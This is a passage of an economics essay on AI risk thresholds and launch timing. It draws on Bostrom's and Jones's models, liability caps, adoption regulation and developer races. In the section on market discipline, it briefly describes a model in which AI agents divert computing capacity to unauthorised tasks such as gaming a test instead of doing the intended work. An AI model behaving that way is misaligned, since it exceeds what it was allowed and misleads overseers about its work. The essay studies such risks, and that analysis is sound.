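Others asked why the main calculation leaves out medical research as another route to longer lives. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would justify a later launch and includes this as a variation. If mortality falls to the 1,400-year level before the launch, the best pause becomes longer, but not dramatically, with a 3 percent discount rate. With a 1.5 percent discount rate and a high starting risk, it can last decades.

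### Rich and poor, old and young

The value of a year of life, v(c), rises with income, so people with different incomes should have different thresholds. The illustrative figures below use Jones's formula with γ = 2 and measure consumption against the US average.

| Consumption | v(c) | Threshold, infinite consumption | Threshold, infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the average | 2.5 | 14.3% | 35.7% |
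| Average | 6 | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| Twice the average | 13 | 3.6% | 27.7% |

When AI only makes people richer, doubling a person's income halves their risk threshold. When AI also lengthens lives, the thresholds of rich and poor people are much closer together, because both gain the same number of years.

The formula stops making sense for very poor people. With γ = 2, it gives negative utility to anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the US average, or about $5,700 a year, which implies that they would be better off dead. Billions of people live on less than that and plainly want to stay alive. The formula can therefore show that moderately poor people would accept more risk than rich people, but it cannot produce a threshold for the whole world.

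Age matters most when waiting is possible. In the illustration where safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, Bostrom's assumptions imply that someone with 10 years left to live should want a launch once the risk falls to 48 percent, and someone with 60 years left once it falls to 13 percent. Starting from 50 percent, the older person would wait about four months and the younger one almost 13 years.

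Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, though he adds that their actual preferences may differ, for example because grandparents care about their grandchildren. If the planner gives extra weight to the worst-off (prioritarianism), the best launch date moves earlier still. Bostrom rejects the view that life beyond about 70 adds little value, which would move the date later. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

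That study also weakens part of his own case. Patients who refuse to give up one month of a year for excellent health rate their present lives at least eleven twelfths as good as healthy ones. Better health alone would then raise their quality of life by less than a tenth, far less than the doubling in some of his calculations. They might still gamble for a longer life, but not for better health alone.

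### Whose threshold should the planner use?

With infinite consumption, everyone reaches the same utility ceiling, so the threshold for a planner who adds up everyone's utility is the average of the individual thresholds. If the three income groups in the table were equally large, that average would be 8.3 percent. A majority vote would give 7.1 percent, the threshold of the middle group, and requiring unanimity would give 3.6 percent.

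Using the average follows from how economists define a social planner, but it is harder to defend for extinction than for ordinary policies. Governments can compensate people who lose from a new road or a trade deal, but nobody can compensate those who accepted too much risk and died. Using the average also means assuming that the poor would share in the gains, although the owners of AI might take most of them.

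### A tenth of humanity, or a one-in-ten chance of extinction

All these calculations treat a disaster that is certain to kill 10 percent of people as equivalent to a 10 percent chance that everyone dies, because each person faces the same chance of death in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people don't feel the two are equally bad, and that accounting for this could lower the thresholds. In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. His 97 percent limit would then also allow a technology that was certain to kill 97 people in every 100 and give the other three a life expectancy of 1,400 years.

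Populations can recover from partial losses, which is one reason to treat the two disasters differently. In Jones's model, population grows in proportion to its size, so a loss of 10 percent is never made up. If humanity would instead last 10,000 years and regain its numbers steadily over a century, losing 10 percent of people would mean losing about 0.05 percent of all future life-years. A 10 percent chance of extinction would mean losing 10 percent of them on average, or 200 times as much. A planner who cares about future people would therefore treat the two disasters differently even without a special dislike of catastrophes.

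A planner may also dislike catastrophes in themselves. Economists represent this with a catastrophe-averse welfare function. It takes the total well-being in each possible outcome, applies a curve that flattens as the total rises, and then averages over the outcomes. Suppose the curve is a square root and the present population counts as 1. The certain loss of a tenth of the people leaves √0.9, about 0.95, while a 10 percent chance of extinction leaves 0.9 on average. The chance of extinction therefore lowers welfare about twice as much. The same curve would roughly halve Jones's thresholds for γ = 2 and 10 percent growth, from 4.9 to 2.5 percent without longer lives, and from 29 to 16 percent with them.

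harsimony tried something similar with population, to fix a problem in a version of the model where AI also raises population growth. The accepted risk in that version rises in a straight line with population growth until society would gamble on near-certain death, and a society that made such gambles repeatedly would be sure to lose one. If AI doubles population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year, the planner would accept a risk of 52 percent. Replacing the size of the population with its logarithm lowers this to 36 percent, and a more strongly curved function lowers it to 8 percent. However, the 36 percent is too high, because harsimony sets the starting population to 1, whose logarithm is zero, so that everyone alive today counts for nothing. With eight billion people, doubling the population would raise its logarithm by only 3 percent, and would justify about that much risk.

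Catastrophe aversion can lead a planner to overrule a unanimous preference. Suppose people must choose between a 9 percent chance of extinction and a disaster that is certain to kill 10 percent of them at random. Everyone who cares only about their own survival would choose the risk of extinction, but the planner with the square-root curve would choose the certain disaster. The planner's choice is easier to justify if people also care about whether humanity continues.

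It is not clear how much people care about future generations. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cites a survey by Schubert and colleagues, which found that people do not consider extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. The essay *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* goes further and rejects the idea that extinction risk deserves extraordinary moral weight. A planner could answer that people's first reactions may change once they think about the generations that would never be born. But no market shows how much people would pay to protect those generations, in the way that wages in dangerous jobs show how much they value their own lives.

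## Why a single developer accepts more risk than the planner

In Jones's simple model, an average person who cares about nobody else accepts exactly the same risk as a planner who cares about everyone. Jones notes that the size of the population cancels out, so both would run the AI for the same length of time.

In his richer model, the planner and a selfish person accept slightly different risks because the planner counts future people and a selfish person does not. Counting them lowers the planner's discount rate by the birth rate. If births add 1 percent to the population each year, an average selfish person with γ = 2 would accept a risk of 8.6 percent for infinite consumption, compared with the planner's 7.1 percent.

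A selfish developer would therefore accept a much larger risk than the planner only if its share of the gains exceeded its share of the losses.

### Shares of the gain and shares of the loss

For a risk-neutral decider, who cares only about the average outcome in dollars (γ = 0), the gain G and the loss L in the threshold G/(G+L) are amounts of money. Going ahead makes money on average when (1−δ)·G > δ·L, or, in odds, when δ/(1−δ) < G/L. If a developer receives a share s of society's gain and bears a share k of society's loss, the highest odds of loss it will accept are s/k times the highest that society would accept.

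In a made-up example, a system would bring Americans gains worth $100 trillion if it worked and would kill all 340 million of them if it failed. At $10 million each, their lives are worth $3,400 trillion, so the planner would accept a risk of failure of up to 100/3,500, or 2.9 percent. An average American would accept the same risk, because that person would gain about $294,000 if the system worked and lose a life worth $10 million if it failed.

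Suppose the firm building the system expects to earn $5 trillion of the $100 trillion and can lose no more than its own value of $1 trillion. Its threshold is 5/6, or 83 percent. The firm receives 5 percent of the gain and bears about 0.03 percent of the loss. The first share is 170 times the second, so the firm accepts odds of 5 to 1, while the planner accepts odds of 1 to 34.

The $1 trillion is realistic for a leading developer. Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 valued it at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including stock options and restricted stock (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026). The $5 trillion is a guess, but the conclusion holds even if it is far off. With a gain of $2 trillion, the firm's threshold would still be 67 percent, and the expected gain would have to drop to $29 billion for the firm's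 threshold to fall to the planner's.

The planner's figure is rougher because it scales up the value people place on small risks to cover a large one, a step Jones avoids. It also depends on how much a life is worth.

| Value of a life | Planner's threshold | Firm's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 5.6% | 83% |
| $10 million | 2.9% | 83% |
| $15 million | 1.9% | 83% |

Risk aversion lowers the planner's threshold further. If the $100 trillion took the form of an 18 percent rise in everyone's consumption for 40 years, Jones's utility function would give thresholds of 2.6 percent with γ = 1, 2.4 percent with γ = 2 and 2.2 percent with γ = 3. The effect is small here because the consumption gain is modest.

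The firm's threshold stays at 83 percent because its profit calculation includes neither the deaths nor anyone's γ, so the gap between the firm and the planner widens as the planner's estimate of the loss grows. Tan finds the same pattern in his model of two rivals, where a more harmful catastrophe widens the gap between the planner's deployment date and the rivals' date.

### Why the firm's loss has a ceiling

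Legal economists have studied ceilings of this kind since the 1980s. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyses people and firms that can't pay in full for the harm they cause. If somebody with assets of $30,000 causes an accident and owes $100,000, they lose only $30,000, so they will treat the prospect of a $100,000 judgment the same as a $30,000 one.

In Shavell's model, a person or firm takes care at a cost of x, and more care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). An accident does harm h, and the party has assets y, which are smaller than h. The activity brings the party a benefit b. For society, the activity is worthwhile if

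b > x + p(x)·h

If the law makes a risk-neutral party pay for any accident it causes, the party goes ahead whenever

b > x + p(x)·y

Shavell's example is an electricity company with assets of $100 million that considers building a nuclear plant, where an accident could cause billions in losses. Suppose, for illustration, that the plant would earn the company an extra $10 million, an accident would cost $5 billion, and precautions cost nothing. The company would build the plant if the chance of an accident were below 10 percent, but building it would be socially worthwhile only if the chance were below 0.2 percent.

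The ceiling also weakens the company's reason to take care once the plant is running. The same happens in the AI illustration, where cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth $35 trillion to society but only $60 billion to the firm. The firm would therefore refuse many safety measures that are worth far more to society than they cost.

Shavell finds that parties with very few assets take no care, and that above that level care rises with wealth. By this logic, a large developer has better incentives than a small one. A start-up worth $1 billion with a chance of earning $100 billion would accept a risk of up to 99 percent.

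Owners could remove the ceiling by insuring against the full harm, but they have little reason to. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would go toward damages they would never have had to pay without insurance.

The ceiling on a company's losses is higher than the money it has in the bank, because bankruptcy also costs the owners the profits they were expecting. A company's market value includes those profits, so the illustration uses it for L. A disaster could still easily exceed that value. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI that kills a million people, which would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. At $10 million a life, the damage would be $10 trillion, about nine times Anthropic's $1.1 trillion value.

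Oxford Law Blogs (2025) lists the judgment-proof problem among three main reasons why leading AI companies underinvest in safety, alongside competition and slow regulation. Lawmakers can also cap what a company pays at far less than its value. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that California's 2025 law on reporting AI risks limits financial penalties to $1 million. That is a millionth of the value of the firm in the illustration.

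A firm can also leave out part of the loss when it is nowhere near bankruptcy. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a single firm that chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on protecting it from attackers. If the firm gives its AI broad access to data and systems, a security breach does more damage. Choi's profit function implies that the best breadth of deployment is

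θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

where θ is the AI's capability, μ is the firm's readiness to use it well, and λ is the severity of a breach. As an illustration, let θ be 4 and μ be 7, and suppose that λ is 6.25 for society but only 4 for the firm, because customers and other outsiders bear the rest. The firm would choose a breadth of 4, twice what the planner would choose.

Investors can take too much risk even when they account for all of their own losses, if they ignore their part in causing them. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms that give computing capacity to AI agents, which use some of it on unauthorised tasks, such as gaming a test instead of doing the intended work. The more capacity the agents misuse across the economy, the higher the chance of a disaster that destroys part of everyone's output. Each investor allows for the disaster when deciding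 how much capacity to buy, but treats its probability as fixed because one investor can hardly change it. Together they therefore buy too much, and a small coordinated cut would make people better off. This result holds in an economy with one sector, but Pinter also builds a two-sector example in which investors buy too little capacity in one of the sectors.

### Would a founder make the same choice?

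The 83 percent threshold is for a company and doesn't account for fear of death. The people who run companies presumably do fear death, so a founder might choose a different threshold. Suppose a founder consumes 100 times the US average, or about $4 million a year, and that this consumption would stay flat without AI.

With γ = 2, an average earner would accept up to a 14 percent risk of death in exchange for infinite consumption, the same as the planner in the earlier calculation. The founder would accept only 0.14 percent, because their utility is already 6.99 and cannot rise above 7. Ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would halve both thresholds.

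| γ | Average earner's threshold | Founder's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 25% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 14% | 0.14% |
| 3 | 7.7% | 0.0008% |

The founder is more careful than the average earner at every value of γ in the table, so a wish to consume more can't explain why someone already rich would accept more risk than the planner.

This conclusion is weaker if γ is 1, because utility then has no ceiling. If AI multiplied everyone's consumption by ten, the average earner would accept a risk of 28 percent and the founder 18 percent. The founder would also accept 28 percent if the founder's own consumption rose 59-fold, which is conceivable for someone who owns much of the winning company.

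The formula probably also exaggerates how careful rich people are. With γ = 2, a year of the founder's life is worth 699 years of the founder's consumption, or $2.8 billion. Over 40 years that comes to $112 billion, which implies that the founder would pay $112,000 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death. Driving a few hundred miles carries about that much risk, and rich people don't usually pay that much to avoid driving. Even so, the founder's threshold would have to be 100 times higher to match the average earner's.

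### Longer life, power and fame

Founders may want things from AI that money can't buy today, such as a longer life. If AI brought infinite consumption and also halved mortality, the founder's threshold in Jones's baseline with γ = 2 would rise from 0.07 percent to 25 percent. This could explain why a founder would take a large risk, but it doesn't explain why a founder would accept more risk than the planner, because the planner counts everybody's longer lives and would accept 30 percent.

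A founder accepts more risk than the planner if the founder is older than average or expects to get the new treatments before other people do, or if the planner counts future generations. In the earlier example, where ordinary medicine would double life expectancy within 200 years, a planner who cared equally about all generations would accept a risk of only 1 percent. Most people now alive, not only founders, would accept more risk than that planner.

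Power and fame are more promising explanations, because Jones's utility function leaves them out. Suppose success would make the founder famous, and fame would add a fixed amount to the founder's well-being every year. With γ = 2, fame would have to add about 1.16 units a year for the founder to accept the same 14 percent risk as the average earner. That is slightly more than the average earner would gain from unlimited wealth, and about a sixth of the founder's present well-being, which is already near the ceiling. Some founders may well value being the person who built AGI that much. But for the founder to accept the firm's 83 percent risk, fame would have to add 35 units a year, five times the founder's present well-being.

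Much of this gain would not count for the planner. When one person gains power over others, the others lose some control over their own lives, and only one founder can be the most famous inventor in history. Power and fame therefore add to the founder's G but little or nothing to society's, and this difference leads the founder to accept more risk than the planner would.

The founder also has less to lose if a catastrophe would come late in their life. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) argues that the danger may arrive decades after the decisions that cause it. Suppose the founder expects to live 40 more years, and any catastrophe would come 30 years after the launch. The founder then risks ten years of life instead of 40, and the threshold rises from 0.14 percent to about 0.6 percent. Delay therefore makes the founder less careful, but not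 nearly enough to explain a threshold as high as the firm's.

### How cautious owners can end up with a risky firm

Shareholders have as much reason to be careful as the founder, because limited liability does not protect them from dying. Suppose a shareholder owns $10,000 worth of shares in the firm from the illustration and would gain $50,000 if the system worked. If that were the only gain, a shareholder with a life worth $10 million should accept a risk of up to 0.5 percent. If the shareholder also received an average American's gain of $294,000, the threshold would be 3.3 percent. That is close to the planner's 2.9 percent, so the gap between the firm and the planner almost disappears when a typical shareholder takes their own survival into account.

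The firm's risk threshold is so much higher because its shareholders don't vote on whether to release a particular system. They hire managers to increase the value of the shares. A small shareholder who objects can sell, but the sale has almost no effect on what the firm does.

Many shareholders also spread their money over hundreds of companies, so the failure of one costs each of them little. Managers therefore have good reason to ignore risk aversion and maximise expected profit when they face most business risks. Diversification should make shareholders more careful about a catastrophe, though, because their other companies would suffer too. If a disaster destroyed the firm and a tenth of the $100 trillion value of other shares, shareholders who owned a slice of everything would lose $11 trillion between them. Their threshold would fall from 83 to 31 percent, and further if part of the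 firm's $5 trillion gain came at the expense of other companies they own. But it would still be more than ten times the planner's, because share prices leave out the value of the lives lost.

Anthropic's filing for its share sale suggests how a company counts these losses. It warns that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. For the risk that AI develops too quickly for adequate safety measures, the filing lists safety incidents, regulation and damage to the company's reputation, which "could adversely affect our business", as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports. Companies have to tell investors about risks to their investment and therefore describe every danger in those terms, so the filing is weak evidence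 of how Anthropic's managers make decisions and better evidence of what a share price can include.

Managers and engineers must still be willing to go along with the firm's choice, although they would die in an extinction too. AI Impacts explains how people who care about humanity could do so. In one example, a person must either deploy the largest AI model so far or try to stop the project. The person thinks models will become an existential threat at some size, but that this one has only a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. Stopping the project would badly damage the person's career, and the person values humanity's future highly, but less than ten times as much as that career.

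The same threshold formula applies to a person who would lose their whole career if the project stopped. If they value humanity's future as much as ten careers, G is 1 and L is 10, so they would accept a risk of up to 9 percent. They would reject a 1 percent risk only if they valued humanity's future at 99 careers or more.

Customers face a similar choice. In another AI Impacts example, someone can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000, and believes that relying on such AI systems is gradually taking control away from humanity. One customer adds very little to the problem, and few people would pay an extra $9,900 to avoid adding to it. Anyone who expects other people to use the AI anyway has even less reason to hold back.

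This account fits how companies work better than one in which a founder would gamble everything for more money, since it only requires people to care about their careers and make one decision at a time. It also shows how small risks can add up. If each new model had a 1 percent chance of being the dangerous one, and each team judged that risk worth taking, the total risk would reach about 10 percent after ten models and 63 percent after a hundred.

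## How fast firms adopt a technology whose harms are still unknown

The 63 percent figure is based on the assumption that every team puts the risk at 1 percent, however many earlier models have turned out to be safe. In practice, people revise their estimates as evidence comes in. The prospect of better evidence can be a reason to wait even when a gamble already looks worthwhile, because some harms cannot be undone.

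In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) work out how long a planner should wait before adopting a new technology such as generative AI, and how much sooner firms would adopt it. They model the many sectors of an economy that could use the technology, rather than a company that develops it.

### When the planner lets a sector in

Each sector can use an old technology, which produces Q_O a year, or a new one, which produces Q_N. The two start out equally productive, but the new one's output grows at a rate g_N, which is higher than the old one's rate, g_O.

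The new technology may also lead to a disaster, such as a flood of disinformation or a wave of cyberattacks. The planner doesn't know whether a disaster is coming and puts the probability at μ. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate of λ a year. From then on, every sector that uses the new technology suffers yearly damage of d times its output. Since d is at least 1, the sector would do better to go back to the old technology, but with probability η it can't. For example, schools may be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it's clear that they harm learning.

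The planner is risk-neutral and discounts the future at a rate of ρ. In the simplest version, a sector should use the new technology once

Q_N − Q_O > μ·λ·η·[Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − 1)·Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the sector's extra output this year. On the right, μ·λ·η is the yearly chance that a disaster strikes and the sector can't switch back. The square brackets contain the loss from being stuck, which is the old technology's output, gone forever, plus the damage in excess of what the new technology produces.

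The planner's estimate of μ falls as long as no disaster occurs. In the main example, the estimate starts at 20 percent, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. The chance that such a disaster has not arrived after 20 years is 37 percent, whereas a safe technology never causes one, so 20 years without a disaster lower the estimate to 8.4 percent.

Acemoglu and Lensman get the 20 percent figure by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser harms. They set the old technology's growth at 2 percent and the discount rate at 4 percent, assume that half the sectors can't switch back, and spread d evenly between 1 and 5. Their formula then gives the following shares of sectors that should be using the new technology.

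| Years without disaster | μ | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

The planner adopts the new technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. With growth of 2.6 percent, the planner waits 18 years to adopt it even there, although it is better than the old technology almost from the start.

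Adoption then speeds up. Expected damage is proportional to μ, so each time μ halves, the planner can tolerate roughly twice as much damage. A fall in μ from 4 to 2 percent therefore lets the planner adopt the technology in far more sectors than a fall from 20 to 18 percent.

### Why faster growth can mean slower adoption

The technology that grows at 3.8 percent gets its first users earlier, after about 9 years, but the planner then spreads it more slowly. It falls behind the other technology after about 22 years and reaches every sector after 59 years instead of 43.

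Faster growth in the technology slows its adoption for two reasons. First, the damage grows with the technology. At a 4 percent discount rate, if a sector is stuck with a net loss that starts at $1 a year and grows at 2.6 percent, the loss has a present value of 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about $71. If the loss grows at 3.8 percent, its present value is $500. Second, delay gives up a smaller share of the technology's value. When growth is nearly as fast as the discount rate, most of that value lies in the distant future, so a few years' delay reduces it very little. As the growth rate g_N approaches the discount rate ρ, adoption falls to zero.

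This result applies only if the new technology grows more slowly than the discount rate, because otherwise the value of the future in the model would be infinite. With a discount rate of 4 percent, the model cannot cover Jones's 10 percent growth or Growiec and Prettner's 30 percent.

The result also depends on the assumption that damage grows in step with the technology. When Acemoglu and Lensman assume fixed damages instead in their *Online Appendix* (2024), faster growth leads to faster adoption. Their equations imply that every sector would adopt after about 21 years with growth of 2.6 percent and about 10 years with 3.8 percent. They argue that many of the feared harms do grow with AI's capabilities, which seems right for cyberattacks and disinformation. But since switching assumptions changes the adoption time from 59 years to about 10, a regulator would need evidence on which assumption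 holds before using the model to set a pace.

Faster growth also speeds up adoption in sectors where the damage is smaller than the technology's output. Gradual adoption is still best there, because waiting can avoid temporary losses. If the size of the damage is uncertain, any chance that it is large lengthens the wait, even when the expected damage is small.

The rising pace also depends on sectors differing in how much damage they would suffer. If they differ instead in how useful the technology is to them, learning can make adoption quick at first and slower later.

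### Firms that count part of the damage

Acemoglu and Lensman then let a firm in each sector choose when to adopt the technology. The firm keeps all of the sector's output as profit but counts only a part f of the damage d. It follows the planner's rule with f in place of d, so it never adopts later than the planner would and usually adopts sooner.

In the example, the damage that firms count, f, is the square root of the full damage, d. Firms in the least harmful sector (d = 1) count all of the damage and enter on time. Firms in the most harmful sector (d = 5) count only 2.2 of the 5, and enter about 13 years too early when the technology grows at 2.6 percent and about 19 years too early when it grows at 3.8 percent.

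Firms can also adopt the technology in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and still be profitable for social media platforms, so one of the most harmful sectors might be among the first to adopt.

This example applies the same numbers, with growth of 2.6 percent, to an economy with two sectors. In manufacturing, d is 2 and firms take 1.5 of it into account. In social media, d is 4 and firms take 1.2 of it into account. The planner would have manufacturers adopt the technology after 29 years and social media firms after 40. Without intervention, manufacturers adopt it after 24 years and social media firms after 21.

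A separate tax on each sector would correct both dates. The tax has to equal the expected damage that the firm leaves out:

tax = μ·λ·η·(d − f)·Q_N/(ρ − g_N)

The tax would start at 18 percent of output for manufacturing and fall to 5 percent by year 29. For social media, it would start at 100 percent and fall to 17 percent by year 40. The tax eventually disappears only if people learn about the danger faster than the technology grows (λ > g_N), as they do here.

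A uniform tax can change when sectors adopt the technology but not the order in which they do, because the firms that take less damage into account always adopt first. In the illustration, a tax high enough to keep social media out until year 40 also keeps manufacturing out 11 years too long. The best uniform tax keeps both sectors out until year 35 and then lets both in. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that a uniform tax can restore the optimum only if firms have more to lose in the sectors where society has more to lose.

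They also consider a regulatory sandbox, which lets less harmful sectors choose whether to adopt the technology and bars the others from adopting it until a set date. In the illustration, regulators would bar adoption in social media until year 40 and leave manufacturing unrestricted.

| | Planner | No policy | Best uniform tax | Social media barred until year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing enters | Year 29 | Year 24 | Year 35 | Year 24 |
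| Social media enters | Year 40 | Year 21 | Year 35 | Year 40 |
| Cost of wrong timing | 0 | 2.05 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

The last row gives the discounted expected loss in years of one sector's initial output. The uniform tax removes about 90 percent of the loss and the bar on social media about 96 percent, so both policies come close to the optimum. Barring social media and charging both sectors manufacturing's tax would restore the optimum exactly.

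Regulators also need less information for a ban than for separate taxes. They must know which sectors are dangerous and roughly when the danger has passed, but not how much of the damage each firm takes into account. Acemoglu and Lensman think it is reasonable to assume regulators know some of this, and point out that the European Union's AI Act already treats "high risk" uses differently from others.

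### Learning by using the technology

In this model, people learn about the danger as time passes, at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2025) objects in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* that many harms show up only in use. If so, pausing adoption delays learning about those harms as well as the harms themselves.

Gans's 2024 draft models a planner who chooses, in each of two periods, what share of the economy uses AI. Full use brings a benefit of b and, if AI is harmful, damage of d, which is larger than b. The planner believes AI is harmful with probability μ. If it is, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy using AI, so full use in that period reveals for certain whether AI is harmful.

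Suppose b is 1, d is 4, and a benefit in the second period is worth 0.9 of the same benefit in the first. If nobody could learn anything, the planner would adopt AI only if μ were below b/d, or 25 percent. If use reveals the harm and the planner can withdraw AI afterwards, full adoption is worthwhile as long as

b − μ·d + 0.9·(1 − μ)·b > 0

The first two terms are the expected result of the first period, and the last is the benefit of continuing if AI proves safe. The planner now goes ahead if μ is below 39 percent, accepting an expected loss in the first period to learn whether AI is safe.

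The next table compares this with what Gans calls lab learning, in which researchers find out about harms without anybody adopting AI. The example assumes that a lab has a 50 percent chance of detecting a harm in the first period if one exists. The figures are calculated from the payoffs in the draft, because two of its printed formulas don't follow from those payoffs.

| Share using AI in the first period | No learning | Lab learning | Learning by use |
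|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 20%, AI can be withdrawn | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| μ = 28%, AI can be withdrawn | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| μ = 20%, AI can't be withdrawn | 100% | 0% | 69% |
| μ = 28%, AI can't be withdrawn | 0% | 0% | 42% |

Learning favours faster adoption when the evidence comes from use and the planner expects AI to do more harm than good (μ = 28 percent). The effect is strongest when people can withdraw AI. If the planner expects more good than harm (μ = 20 percent) and people can't withdraw AI, learning favours delay, whether the evidence comes from use or from the lab. Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay corresponds to learning in the lab about AI that people can't withdraw.

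Which kind of learning is realistic depends on the harm. Gans accepts that testing before release works for medicines and buildings, but thinks it works less well when the harm depends on how people respond. For example, a social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but change behaviour over several years.

Gans's case for fast adoption assumes that finding the harm takes wide use. Suppose instead that a trial in a tenth of the economy would certainly reveal it. With μ at 28 percent and AI that people can't withdraw, the trial would have an expected value of 0.56, compared with 0.03 for adoption by 42 percent of the economy. That would favour small trials over a fast rollout. Gans (2024) himself recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*. Acemoglu and Lensman also suggest that experiments in a few sectors may be worthwhile if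 early use helps people learn.

Gans's model contains no firms, so it can't show that firms adopt at the right pace. A firm may adopt early because it ignores part of the harm, and may then have little interest in reporting what it finds. Gans notes that Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles have found firms' incentives to learn about AI's harms to be generally weaker than society's. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they propose that the regulator choose between immediate release and a controlled trial, and after a trial decide whether to release or withdraw the system. In a follow-up, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), Gans finds that rules that apply after harm has occurred, liability in particular, often work better than restrictions in advance.

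### A disaster that nobody survives

Both models assume that some people survive a disaster and can respond to it. Acemoglu and Lensman measure damage as lost output and acknowledge that this may not suit existential risk, although they base their 20 percent figure on a survey about existential risk. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's paper, presents their argument for delay as covering at least the non-existential risks, but disputes its assumption that people can discover the harms without using the technology.

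Learning by use would lose most of its benefit if the harm were extinction. Gans's 39 percent threshold assumes that people can withdraw AI. It equals G/(G+L), where G is 1.9, the benefit over both periods, and L is 3, the net damage in one period. L covers only one period because the planner stops as soon as the harm appears. If the harm were extinction, L would be the value of the whole future. If that value were 100, the threshold would fall to 1.9 percent.

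Waiting might not help. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, years without a disaster are evidence that the technology is safe, because any disaster would come whether or not anybody used it. If a system could kill everyone only when somebody ran it, people would learn nothing about its safety by leaving it switched off. They would have to learn from laboratory tests or from smaller accidents with the same cause. They could also learn by running the system, but lowering μ, the probability that it is dangerous, from 20 to 8.4 percent in this way would mean accepting a 13 percent chance of extinction over 20 years.

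## How competition between developers adds risk

A developer with rivals has another reason to accept danger, because being careful may let a less careful rival win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this pressure that later papers on AI races still cite.

### Cutting safety to finish first

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability δ = 1 − s and otherwise works.

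A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working system, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a working system. The number e measures hostility between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In this model, the only drawback of safety for a team is that it sets the team back in the race. If every team chose complete safety, the most capable one would still win and there would be no disaster. A planner who did not care which team won would choose complete safety for every team, so all the danger in the model comes from competition.

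Suppose the teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s·e more than losing, so the team gains ε·s·e/μ. The extra danger costs it ε/n, because it matters only if this team wins, which happens one time in n. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ/(e·n)

and the teams choose complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. When another team joins, a cut in safety still adds just as much to the chance of winning, but each team is less likely to be the one whose system fails. Every team therefore cuts more.

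The figures below, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, give the risk of disaster when μ is 2, meaning that the best possible team's advantage over the worst is twice what a team gains by dropping all its precautions.

| Teams and hostility | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
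| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have any chance of winning. When every team knows everything, the leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions far enough to overtake it. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 0.5, the safety level is 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster.

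The risk is sometimes lower when teams know each other's capability. With two teams and both μ and e at 0.5, it is 78 percent if the teams know only their own capability and 67 percent if they also know each other's. More teams can also make the race safer when μ is large and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the risk is 2.1 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five.

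### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

Safety also takes money and computing power that a firm could use for speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms that divide limited resources between the two. More speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and more safety lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry devotes more to speed and less to safety, so AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe if a firm builds it.

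The expected loss from racing, described earlier, arises only when the number of firms exceeds a critical level. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that level.

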